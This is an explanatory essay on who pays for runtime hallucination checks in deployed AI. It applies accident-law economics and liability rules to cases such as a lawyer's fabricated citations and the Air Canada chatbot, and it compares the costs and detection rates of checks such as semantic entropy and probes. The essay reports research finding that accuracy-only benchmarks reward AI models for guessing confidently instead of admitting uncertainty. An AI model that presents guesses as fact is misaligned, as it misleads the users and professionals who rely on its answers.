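# Who pays for runtime error checking in deployed AI, and how liability changes its adoption

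## Runtime checks, the people who can pay for them, and three legal rules

A runtime check tests a deployed AI system's answer before anyone relies on it. One common kind, the multi-sample check, has the model answer the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a sign of error. Such checks can catch some hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. They also add a cost to every question, and the company that would have to pay it is often not the one that suffers when an answer is wrong. The economics of accidents, a field that developed around cases such as road traffic and pollution, deals with this mismatch and offers a way to work out when a company will pay for checks on its AI and how liability law changes that decision.

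### One false citation

In August 2025 a New York lawyer, Steven Feldman, sent a federal court a proposed brief that cited a nonexistent case, *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C., LLC*. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla concluded that Feldman had used AI to produce the citation and failed to verify it. By Feldman's own count, 14 of the 60 cases in an earlier brief also did not exist.

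Feldman could have checked the earlier brief cheaply at a bar association library, using the legal database Westlaw or its rival Lexis, but he did not have time to go before filing it. He had subscribed to a research service called Casetext, but by his account he gave it up as too expensive after Thomson Reuters bought it and merged it into Westlaw. He told the judge that he had put the brief through three rounds of review by AI programs.

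The false citations had consequences for several people. On February 5, 2026, Failla entered a default judgment against Feldman's client, Affable Avenue, which therefore lost the trademark suit without a ruling on its arguments. She was punishing a long pattern of unchecked filings and evasive answers, not a single error. The client's remedy now is presumably a malpractice suit against the lawyer, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) pointed out. A lawyer for another defendant had spent hours finding the false citations and writing to the court about them. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports what appears to be a later order in the same case, in which a New York federal judge required the sanctioned lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his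 use of AI. No AI company was a party to the case.

Under current law, the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its content whichever tool drafted it, according to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), but courts have not yet settled whether the maker of a legal research tool is liable for the tool's failures.

The developer is the company that trains the AI model. The deployer is the business that builds the model into a service for its own customers or staff, such as a seller of legal research software. "Provider" means either one where the difference does not matter. It does matter in certain discrimination suits, where a 2026 Colorado law divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame, as *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) explains. A professional user is a doctor, lawyer or other expert who relies on AI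 output in work for clients, though the clients may never see the tool.

With a different service, someone else can bear the loss. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives, and it wrongly suggested that he could apply for one after booking. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims decision from British Columbia, Rivers (2024) made the airline pay damages, which were C$650.88 according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*. The decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI at all, as the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes. New Zealand's Commerce Commission also held deployers responsible in guidance issued in November 2026. Businesses are answerable for what their AI tools tell customers, even when they bought the tool from someone else, according to the summary in News Wire's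 *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026).

Sometimes an AI error harms someone who neither provided nor used the system. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. People searching the web saw these summaries, which harmed the publishers' reputations. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that a Munich court had issued a temporary injunction against Google.

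### Paying once and paying every time

Providers can reduce errors before release, by training the model better and testing it harder, or they can catch errors at runtime. Training and testing cost the same however many questions the model answers, but a runtime check has to run for each answer, because one correct answer doesn't show that the next will be correct. If a check costs two cents and a service handles ten million questions a month, checking every answer costs $200,000 a month, and that doubles if traffic doubles.

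The recurring cost pays for checking each answer. No amount of training guarantees that a model will never invent a case name, but software can look up each name the model produces.

Better training also lowers the value of a runtime check, because with fewer errors left to catch, each check prevents less harm on average. The check still costs the same, and may cost more if a person does it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues from research on inspection that verifying highly accurate output can cost more than verifying sloppy output, because people disproportionately miss rare targets. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep human supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

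### Who runs the check and who pays for it

The party that runs a check may not be the one that finally pays for it. When a provider runs a check, the expense first reduces its profits. If the provider can raise its prices, its customers pay instead, and a deployer charged more by a developer may pass the increase on to its own customers. When the provider runs no check, either users spend their own time checking, or nobody checks and the victims of uncaught errors bear the losses.

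The time users spend checking AI output is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in any provider's accounts. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, a 2026 study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, participants described verification as a routine step before they used or shared AI output, so these firms were using staff hours for runtime checks. A sales and marketing lead explained that even an answer that seemed "quite correct" required further research to find reference points to defend it. Another participant went to Google for research.

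Users do not always take the time to check, though. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that people rely on an AI more when checking its output takes more effort. This is a problem for any provider that leaves the checking to its users, because many will skip a laborious check, saving themselves time while victims bear losses from the errors they miss. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar result for businesses in a theoretical model. In the model, deployers hire expert checkers where failure would be expensive, for instance because of liability. Where an expert's check costs more than the verification budget, the AI works without expert oversight.

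Professionals have less freedom to skip the check. A lawyer may not rely on an AI tool without verification or review, as *From Process to Evidence* (2026) sets out, but she has several options when verifying is expensive:

- decline the task
- do the work without the tool
- use the tool only for the parts of the task where its output is dependable and she can verify it
- verify everything, even if that means redoing the work
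- verify what she can, accept the remaining risk and certify the result

Full verification takes hours, which the client pays for under hourly billing and the law firm absorbs under a fixed fee. Partial verification leaves some risk with the client, and perhaps with the lawyer too if the client sues. By contrast, the tribunal in the Air Canada case thought an ordinary consumer could not be expected to check one part of a company's website against another, according to Business Law Today.

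### The economic model of accidents

How much checking is worth paying for? Economists approach the question with three quantities. Let x be spending on precaution, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm if the accident happens. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey by an economist at Harvard Law School, takes the social aim to be making this total as small as possible:

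x + p(x)h

The expected harm, p(x)h, is the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it causes. Each additional dollar spent on precaution lowers p, but by less than the dollar before. The best level of precaution, which Shavell calls x*, is therefore the point at which one more dollar spent saves one dollar of expected harm, or −p′(x*)h = 1.

For a runtime check, x is the full cost of checking one answer, including computing, the user's wait and the value of any correct answers the check holds back. The invented figures below show the calculation for one assistant at four levels of checking.

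| Check on each answer | Cost x | Chance of a harmful error p(x) | Total if h = $10 | Total if h = $100 | Total if h = $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0.20% | **$0.02** | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Light | $0.02 | 0.10% | $0.03 | $0.12 | $10.02 |
| Medium | $0.05 | 0.06% | $0.056 | **$0.11** | $6.05 |
| Heavy | $0.15 | 0.04% | $0.154 | $0.19 | **$4.15** |

The same assistant warrants no check when a wrong answer costs $10, a medium check when it costs $100, and the heaviest check when it costs $10,000. Even the right amount of checking leaves some errors, so an error doesn't prove that a provider spent too little. With the medium check, six in every 10,000 answers still do harm, but preventing one more would cost more than the $100 it would save.

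In Shavell's model, each repetition of an activity adds its own precaution, x, and expected harm, p(x)h, so the total over z repetitions is z(x + p(x)h). This suits a check that runs once per question. Here z, the activity level, is the number of questions the service answers, and choosing it is a separate decision from choosing how carefully to answer each one.

The formula includes everyone's costs, but a company deciding whether to buy a check counts only its own. Economists call the costs its decision imposes on others externalities. Suppose the provider in the $100 error example expects to pay only a tenth of the harm, because most victims never sue. Its expected loss is then $10 per error, so its cheapest choice is to run no check. The total cost to society is 20 cents per answer, when 11 cents was possible. At ten million questions a month, the difference is $900,000 a month.

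So far only the provider could prevent the accident, but in practice users can check answers too. Shavell's fuller version adds their spending, y, so the aim is to minimize x + y + p(x,y)h. One influential answer to who should take the precaution is the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the accident most cheaply. The idea goes back to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, Coleman called Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) the most important book in fifty years on the theory of tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. Brown's *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (1973) put the economics of precaution into mathematical form and proved the basic results on how liability rules affect care.

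Shavell notes that the concept of the least-cost avoider assumes either party could prevent the accident entirely on its own. The false citation nearly fits this assumption. Feldman could have looked up one case, or the software could have compared every case name with a database before displaying it, and either step would probably have exposed *Himmelstein v. Comcast*. Many other errors don't fit. If an AI tool leaves a relevant fact out of a long summary, a provider's check and a user's reading may each catch the omission only some of the time, and minimizing total cost may require both.

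### Negligence, strict liability and disclosure

Under negligence, an injurer pays only if it took less than reasonable care. In the model, a court sets a required level of precaution, and an injurer pays h when harm occurs only if it spent less than that level. If a court required the medium check in the table, a provider that ran it would owe nothing for the six harmful errors in 10,000 that the check missed. Shavell describes negligence as the dominant form of liability. Rivers held Air Canada liable under this rule, finding that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.

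Strict liability makes the injurer pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. The provider with the medium check would pay for all six of those errors. This rule applies mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Product liability is nominally strict, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a drift toward negligence in American law. A person harmed by a product's design must show that a reasonable alternative design existed, and a person complaining about warnings must show that they were inadequate. Manufacturing defects still carry liability without proof of fault.

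A disclosure rule requires or rewards telling users about risks and error rates, and leaves users to decide how to respond. It need not make anyone pay after an accident. Its economic basis is an argument found in *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008), an entry in an economics dictionary. If buyers know a product's risks perfectly, they will pay less for a risky one, so the seller has the right incentive to reduce the risk even without liability. A law firm that knew how often a research assistant invents cases could choose a better one, bargain over the price, or set aside time to look up every citation itself.

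## What a check costs and which errors it catches

A provider deciding whether to buy a check needs to know what it costs per answer and how many errors it would stop. Researchers have measured both, mostly on small open models that answer short factual questions. Some checks use about ten times as much computing as others but often detect no more errors.

### Semantic entropy, step by step

The best-known multi-sample check is semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it to catch confabulations, their word for hallucinations that are arbitrary as well as wrong. A model that confabulates may well give a different answer if someone asks again. The method builds on a measure that Kuhn, one of the team, and others had proposed in 2023. It needs no list of correct answers, so it can run on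 questions that nobody has asked before. It has four steps:

1. The model answers the same question K times, at a setting that makes its choice of words partly random.
2. A smaller program, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, sorts the answers into groups. Two answers share a group only if each follows from the other.
3. The check computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all the groups.
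4. If the entropy exceeds a threshold that the provider chose beforehand, the check flags the answer.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and five samples come back: "Canberra", "Sydney", "It's Canberra", "Melbourne" and "The capital is Canberra". The first answer opens a group. "Sydney" doesn't follow from "Canberra", so it opens a second. "It's Canberra" joins the first group, "Melbourne" opens a third, and the last answer joins the first. The groups hold three-fifths, one-fifth and one-fifth of the answers, so the entropy is:

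−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.44 + 0.46 + 0.46 ≈ 1.37

Five answers with the same meaning would have an entropy of 0, and five with different meanings would have an entropy of 2.32. With the threshold at 1, the check flags this question. If the provider was about to show the user "Canberra", the flag is a false alarm. If all five samples had been "Sydney", the entropy would have been 0 and the check would have missed the error.

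Five answers can form only seven combinations of group sizes, so a five-sample check has seven possible scores. This limits how finely a provider can adjust the threshold. More samples give a finer scale but cost more.

Grouping answers by meaning prevents three phrasings of "Canberra" from being counted as disagreement. But the two-way rule, which groups two answers only if each implies the other, can still separate answers that are both right. For example, "November 1989" implies "1989", but "1989" does not imply "November 1989", so a program that applies the rule strictly puts them in different groups and the entropy rises.

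Semantic entropy did well in its first tests. According to a review for clinicians, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, it consistently detected errors better than measures based on the probabilities of individual words, and withholding the doubtful answers made the remaining ones more accurate. Later comparisons have been less favorable.

### Five kinds of check

Studies usually score a check by its AUROC, the probability that the check rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect check scores 1.

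The table below draws on three studies. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, using four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports the computation used with Google's Gemma-2-9B as a multiple of that needed for one unchecked answer. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tests judges and source comparison on only 600 answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, so the rows for those two methods deserve less weight.

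| Check | What it needs | Computing (unchecked answer = 1) | Added time per 100 answers | AUROC | Source of AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities (perplexity) | The probability of each word in the answer | 1.1 | 4.5 s | 0.65–0.73 | *OpenHalDet* |
| Internal-state probe (SAPLMA) | Access to the model's internals, and answers marked right or wrong | 1.3 | 4.6 s | 0.73–0.78 | *OpenHalDet* |
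| Multi-sample (semantic entropy) | Permission to ask again | About 5 with five samples, 10.8 with ten | 444 s with five samples | 0.58–0.62 | *OpenHalDet* |
| The model judging its own answer | One more call to the model | No figure | 174 s | 0.67–0.72 | *OpenHalDet* |
| A second model as judge | Another model | No figure | No figure | 0.51 | Cherif |
| Comparison with source documents | Relevant documents and an entailment program | No extra answers from the model | No figure | 0.58 | Cherif |

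The times come from *OpenHalDet*, which ran a 3-billion-parameter model on a single GPU, and exclude the time spent generating the original answer. Other hardware would give different times, but the differences between methods are large. If generating one answer cost a provider one cent (an invented price), then at these multiples a token-probability check would add a tenth of a cent and a five-sample check would add four cents. At ten million questions a month, the first would cost $10,000 and the second $400,000.

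**Token probabilities.** A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. One check uses perplexity, a score that rises as the average probability of the chosen tokens falls. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) points out that this check adds no delay and no cost beyond that of the answer, because it is simple arithmetic on numbers the model has already produced. The paper also notes that many of the interfaces through which companies rent out models don't reveal these probabilities. A deployer that rents a model may therefore be unable to run the cheapest check, even though the developer could.

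A newer version, based on the model's uncertainty at each token, does about as well as sampling. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) describes a score that combines the average uncertainty with the highest and compares both with the usual pattern in earlier answers. Across 80 pairings of a model with a dataset, the paper found no statistically significant difference between this score and semantic entropy, a sampling method. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the score reached 0.74 and semantic entropy 0.60. The paper used the same answers to set up the score and to test it, which may inflate its results.

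**Internal-state probes.** A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a model as the model processes a question or writes an answer. Developers train it on answers that a person or another model has marked right or wrong. SAPLMA, an early probe, was among the strongest methods in *OpenHalDet*, which trained and tested it on different questions from the same datasets. When Chen and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, its AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.64. Semantic entropy, which needs no such training, scored 0.72 on the second dataset. Chen and colleagues' own probe costs 2.3 times as much as an unchecked answer, and its AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.80.

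Probes also need many marked answers. In its timing runs, *OpenHalDet* used at most 100 examples from each of four datasets, and the probe SAPLMA scored 0.58. With the same model and the full datasets, SAPLMA averaged 0.72. Providers don't pay for marking on every check, as they do for sampling, but they may have to pay for it again for each new subject or model.

**Multi-sample checks** work with any model that can answer the same question more than once, including one that a deployer rents and can't inspect. Almost all the time goes into generating the extra answers. In the *OpenHalDet* timings, a check that counted shared words among five samples took 435 seconds per 100 answers, only nine seconds less than semantic entropy, which groups samples by meaning. The word-counting check also had a higher average AUROC on all four models, which casts some doubt on the idea that sampling works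 because of grouping by meaning.

The delay can be shorter than the extra computing suggests, because a provider can generate the samples at the same time. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) generated nine samples together. Users still wait for the slowest sample and the comparison, and the provider still pays for all nine.

A **model as judge** reads the question and the finished answer and rates whether the answer is correct. It can't start until the answer is complete, so it adds to the user's wait, by about 1.7 seconds per answer in the *OpenHalDet* timings. Models judging their own answers beat semantic entropy in that study, but Bouchard and Chauhan found that judges did consistently worse than both sampling and token probabilities. In Cherif's tests, a separate judge did little better than chance because it gave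 nearly every answer the same score. A judge can also hallucinate, since it is itself a language model.

**Comparison with source documents.** This check splits an answer into separate claims and tests whether a reliable document supports each one. It suits a service that already has the documents, such as an airline's chatbot with the airline's fare rules. The entailment program Cherif tried for this tended to rate any fluent text as well supported. It scored 0.41, worse than chance, on factual questions people typed into Google. The comparison is much easier when the claim is narrow and the record is complete, as when checking a case name against a legal database.

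How well a check catches errors depends as much on the kind of task as on the kind of check. None of the methods in *OpenHalDet* scored above 0.70 on summaries, where semantic entropy scored between 0.52 and 0.56. On tasks that required the model to call a software tool correctly, SAPLMA scored between 0.86 and 0.93.

Published scores can differ widely even for the same model and dataset. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.88 for semantic entropy with Llama 3.2 3B on the TriviaQA dataset, while *OpenHalDet* reports 0.79. A provider therefore can't assume that a published detection rate will hold for its own customers' questions.

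### Errors the model repeats

Sampling detects inconsistent answers, so it can't catch an error the model makes every time. Li, Dai and Li had Llama 3 8B answer each question in a reading-comprehension dataset ten times. For about 12% of its hallucinations, all ten answers were identical. No entropy threshold can separate these errors from correct answers that were also identical all ten times, because both have an entropy of zero.

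Phillips and colleagues call such answers "confidently wrong" and found that some models give them more often than others. Many of the answers that Alibaba's Qwen3 4B gave to trivia questions had semantic entropy at or near zero, and these included both right and wrong answers. A probe that read the model's internal state after the question but before the answer gave them a range of scores, and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. The probe scored higher than semantic entropy on Qwen (0.89 to 0.84) but lower on Llama 3.2 3B (0.81 to 0.88).

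The two methods catch partly different errors, so the researchers combined them. The combined score generally beat semantic entropy alone across four models and three datasets. The main exception was a set of difficult medical questions, where adding the probe did not reliably bring the error rate closer to its target. The models got so many of these questions wrong that the probe was hard to calibrate.

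In Cherif's tests, the problem was severe enough that semantic entropy rated correct answers as slightly riskier than wrong ones, because the very small models tended to settle on a common misconception when they were wrong and to phrase correct answers in varied ways. Cherif reversed the scores before reporting them, and even then semantic entropy reached only 0.53.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models have this problem more often. In *OpenHalDet*, semantic entropy scored 0.79 on TriviaQA for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 0.71 for one with 8 billion and 0.70 for one with 70 billion. This decline would fit larger models making most of their remaining errors consistently, but scores on the other datasets both rose and fell with model size.

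One response is to change the model so that its errors vary more. Li, Dai and Li trained three models further on sets of differently worded answers with the same meaning. For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.73 to 0.84. Ordinary further training without the varied answers raised it to 0.80, so the variety accounted for the smaller part of the gain. The extra training is a one-time expense, but the provider still has to pay for several samples of every answer.

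Token probabilities, like semantic entropy, can miss errors that a model makes confidently. Villani and colleagues acknowledge that if a model assigns a high probability to every word of a false statement, its token scores look the same as those for a true one. Comparison with a source can catch such errors because it does not depend on the model's uncertainty. If a research tool had produced *Himmelstein v. Comcast* ten times out of ten, semantic entropy would have been zero, but a search of a case database would still have found no such case.

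### Thresholds and false alarms

A check gives each answer a score, and the provider decides how high a score must be to flag an answer. Lowering this threshold catches more errors but also withholds more correct answers. In a method described by Phillips and colleagues, the provider first decides what share of the answers it shows may be wrong, say 10%. It then takes a batch of answers already marked right or wrong and finds the threshold that lets through the most answers while keeping the share of wrong ones among them at or below 10%. A stricter target usually lowers coverage, the share of questions that still get an answer.

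Some target error rates can't be met while still answering a useful share of questions. Suppose 15% of answers with zero semantic entropy, meaning that all the samples agree, are wrong. A provider that displays only those answers will still have a 15% error rate, because semantic entropy can't sort them further. Phillips and colleagues found a similar limit with the model Ministral 8B on biomedical questions. Checks based on entropy alone could not bring errors down to 15% without refusing nearly every question. When the researchers set a threshold to meet a strict target, the actual error rate stayed well above that target. Adding the probe lowered the minimum error rate they could reach.

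Chen and colleagues tested semantic entropy, a typical check, on 2,000 wrong and 2,000 correct trivia answers. It caught 72% of the wrong answers, and its overall accuracy was 69%. Because the two groups were the same size, overall accuracy is the average of the share of wrong answers caught and the share of correct answers let through. The check therefore raised false alarms on about a third of the correct answers.

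Real services usually give far fewer wrong answers than right ones, so many of a check's flags can be false alarms. If 500 of 10,000 answers (5%) are wrong and the check performs as it did in the test, it will catch 359 errors and raise 3,179 false alarms, which means nine in ten flags will be on correct answers. The median error rate in the experiments by Villani and colleagues was 27%, and at that rate a little over half of the flags would be false alarms. As a model improves, a larger share of the flags on its answers will be false alarms unless the check improves too.

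The cost of a false alarm depends on what the provider does with flagged answers. If it withholds them, users lose thousands of correct answers, and if it sends them to a person, that person must read about ten answers to find one error. Either can cost more than the computing. The provider can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the check then misses more of the 500 errors.

A threshold that works for one kind of question can also fail badly on another. The small models in Cherif's study got 93% of answers wrong on a dataset built around popular misconceptions, but only 2.5% wrong on multiple-choice science questions. Thresholds set on the first dataset flagged so many correct answers on the second that the flags were almost useless. A general-purpose assistant receives both kinds, so its provider would need either several thresholds or a way to tell them apart.

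### Checking only the doubtful answers

A provider can save money by running a cheap check on every answer and an expensive one only where the cheap check finds a risk. If the cheap check costs c₁, the expensive one costs c₂, and a share q of answers gets both checks, the average cost per answer is c₁ + qc₂. The saving is large when c₂ is much larger than c₁ and q is small.

Cherif built a system of this kind. A classifier estimated each answer's risk from features such as the question's complexity, its subject and the answer's length. The system sent the 40% of answers with the lowest risk to the entailment program, which needs no extra answers, and the other 60% to checks that each need five extra answers. It therefore averaged three extra answers per question instead of five, which cut the cost by a factor of about 1.7. Cherif estimated the system's AUROC at 0.634, compared with 0.688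 for running the best check on every answer. That estimate is an upper bound, because it depends on how well the classifier sorts the answers.

Chen and colleagues found that a token-probability check caught 66.5% of errors in trivia answers and flagged 35% of correct answers. The table applies their rates for two of the checks described above to the same 10,000 answers, 500 of them wrong, and assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently.

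| What the provider runs | Errors caught (of 500) | False alarms (of 9,500) | Computing (unchecked answer = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities on every answer | 333 | 3,325 | 1.1 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples, on every answer | 359 | 3,179 | 10.8 |
| Semantic entropy only on answers the token check flags | 239 | 1,113 | 4.7 |

Running semantic entropy on everything catches 26 more errors than the token check but uses nearly ten times as much computing. Running the two in sequence uses less than half as much computing as semantic entropy alone and cuts false alarms by about two-thirds, but it misses 120 errors that semantic entropy would have caught, because the token check rated them as safe and they never reached the second stage.

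The provider can catch some of the errors that the first check misses by lowering that check's threshold, which sends more answers to the second check and raises q. The independence assumption also probably overstates somewhat how well the sequence removes false alarms. Both checks respond to the model's uncertainty, so if one flags a correct answer, the other is likely to flag it too.

The same overlap limits how well the sequence catches errors that the model repeats with high confidence, since neither stage detects them well. A provider worried about them would do better to choose answers for the second stage by their content. Software can recognize a case citation, a drug dose or a refund deadline regardless of the model's confidence, and send only those answers for comparison with a source.

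## When a provider pays without legal pressure

Even without liability, the provider bears some of the harm from wrong answers, because it loses customers and misses out on the higher prices some buyers would pay for accuracy. Sometimes that is enough to make a check worth buying.

### The decision rule

Let p be the share of answers that are wrong and h the average harm per wrong answer. Without a check, each answer carries an expected harm of ph. Now suppose a check costs c per answer, catches a share d of the errors and raises a false alarm on a share f of the correct answers. Each false alarm costs a, the value of a correct answer that the user doesn't get. With the check, the total cost per answer is:

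c + (1 − p)fa + p(1 − d)h

The last term is the harm from errors the check misses. The check is worthwhile for society if this total is smaller than ph, which simplifies to:

**p × d × h > c + (1 − p) × f × a**

The left side is the harm the check prevents, and the right side is the check's cost in computing and lost correct answers. The rule assumes that a flagged error does no harm. The value h is an average over all errors, most of which may be harmless. If one wrong answer in 1,000 costs somebody $5,000 and the rest cost nothing, h is $5.

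For a provider that bears only a share s of the harm, h becomes s × h. The right side stays the same if the provider pays for the computing and loses when false alarms annoy users.

An invented example shows how much s matters. An answer costs $0.01 to produce, and 4% of answers are wrong. A multi-sample check generates five extra answers for $0.05, catches 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct answers, losing $0.10 on each. Out of 10,000 answers, 400 are wrong and the check catches 240 of them. The samples cost $500 and the 960 false alarms cost $96, so stopping the 240 errors costs $596, or $2.48 each. The check is worthwhile if the average error does more than $2.48 of harm. A provider that bears 5% of the harm will buy it only if that figure is at least about $50.

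The provider could instead use a probe, which reads the model's internal state. Suppose it costs $0.001 per answer and catches 45% of errors, with the same false alarms. It stops 180 errors for $106, or $0.59 each. Switching from the probe to the five samples stops 60 more errors for another $490, or $8.17 for each additional error. For society, the probe is the better choice when h is between $0.59 and $8.17, and the samples are better above that. For a provider with a 5% share, the thresholds are about $12 and $163.

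Legal research could easily fall between these figures. If one false citation in 1,000 led to a $39,000 payment like the one in New York and the others did no harm, h would be $39. The five samples would then be worth their cost to society, but a provider with a 5% share would buy only the probe.

### Consumer chatbots and cheaper computing

Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in a September 2025 article for The Conversation that the economics of consumer AI favor confident guessing. Checks multiply the computing each question needs, and people who ask casual questions prefer an answer to an admission of uncertainty. Xing thought the extra computing was justified where errors are expensive. In the decision rule, consumer chatbots have a low h and a high a, while many business uses have a high h.

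The computing part of this argument has weakened because the price of a given level of ability keeps falling. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the score of September's GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. The software developer Simon Willison pointed to a DeepSeek model that cost about $0.028 per task when models of similar or lower ability cost ten times more. These figures are for long benchmark tasks, but single answers of a given quality should get cheaper in much the same way.

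The table shows what a fall of that size would do to the example.

| Check | Cost per answer | Pays above this h, if the provider bears all harm | Pays above this h, if it bears 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five samples | $0.05 | $2.48 | $50 |
| Five samples at 15% of the price | $0.0075 | $0.71 | $14 |
| Five samples, free computing | $0 | $0.40 | $8 |
| Cheap probe | $0.001 | $0.59 | $12 |

Even if computing were free, the threshold for the five samples would be $0.40, because false alarms would still cost the provider something. Xing's point about what users want has therefore held up better than the point about computing. If each false alarm cost the provider $1 instead of $0.10, perhaps because users switched to a more confident rival, the threshold for the five samples would rise to $6.08, and free computing would lower it only to $4.00. The probe's threshold would be $5.39, so it would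 lose most of its advantage.

Better models also make checks less worthwhile. If the error rate fell from 4% to 1%, the samples would catch only 60 errors in 10,000 answers, and each would cost $9.98 to stop. With the 85% fall in the price of computing as well, the threshold would be $2.90, a little higher than at the start. Cheaper computing therefore may not lead providers to check more if models also improve.

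### Test scores that reward guessing

Providers advertise their models' scores on public tests, and most of these tests reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students in an exam. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank, a student should never leave a blank.

Suppose a model's answer has a probability q of being right, and a test gives one point for a right answer and deducts L points for a wrong one. Guessing earns q − (1 − q)L on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is better whenever q is greater than L/(1 + L). With no penalty, guessing is better if the model has any chance of being right. With a penalty of 3 points, guessing is better only above 75% confidence, and with a penalty of 9, only above 90%.

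Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading guide "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

On a test like this, a check that withholds doubtful answers can lower a model's score but never raise it. Replacing a wrong answer with "I don't know" gains nothing, and withholding a correct one loses a point. The scoring in effect sets h to zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini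 first, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the research, tested the effect on an actual multi-sample check. Four leading models answered each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice, and each model then judged whether its own two answers were consistent. If they were, it submitted the first, and otherwise it declined to answer. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's scores with and without a one-point penalty for errors.

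| Model | Correct, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors from three of the models and one-third of Claude's, but every model's accuracy fell. A provider that cared mainly about its rank on an accuracy leaderboard would leave the check out.

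These results also help to judge the invented example, since they come from much stronger models than most tests of checks. The example's detection rate of 60% is in line with three of the four. Its false-alarm rate of 10% is somewhat optimistic, as the check withheld between 8% and 27% of the correct answers. Its price of a cent per answer looks reasonable, because the experiment cost $2,779, or roughly three cents for each question put to each model under each of five scoring rules, and those three cents covered two answers, the comparison and the grading.

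When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the check improved every model's score at every penalty they tried, including zero. At zero, declining to answer could not help, so each model used its two attempts to pick the better answer. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks to announce their penalties. They acknowledge that this is unlike ordinary use, where people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it needs to be.

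Better scoring would fix the leaderboards, but it would not give providers the right penalty in the market. Suppose a wrong answer harms a user nine times as much as a right one helps. The model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. If a provider earns the full value of right answers but bears only 5% of the harm from wrong ones, its penalty for a wrong answer is 0.45 times the value of a right one, instead of 9 times. Its most profitable policy is then to have the model answer whenever it is more than about 31% confident.

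### How often leading models guess

At least one prominent test now penalizes errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks difficult factual questions and reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't fully correct, including refusals. This is roughly how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly.

In late 2026 this rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. It was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis. The rate counts wrong guesses as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. If two models each answered 60% of the questions correctly, one with a rate of 59% would answer about 24% of all questions wrong, and one with a rate of 4% would answer under 2% wrong.

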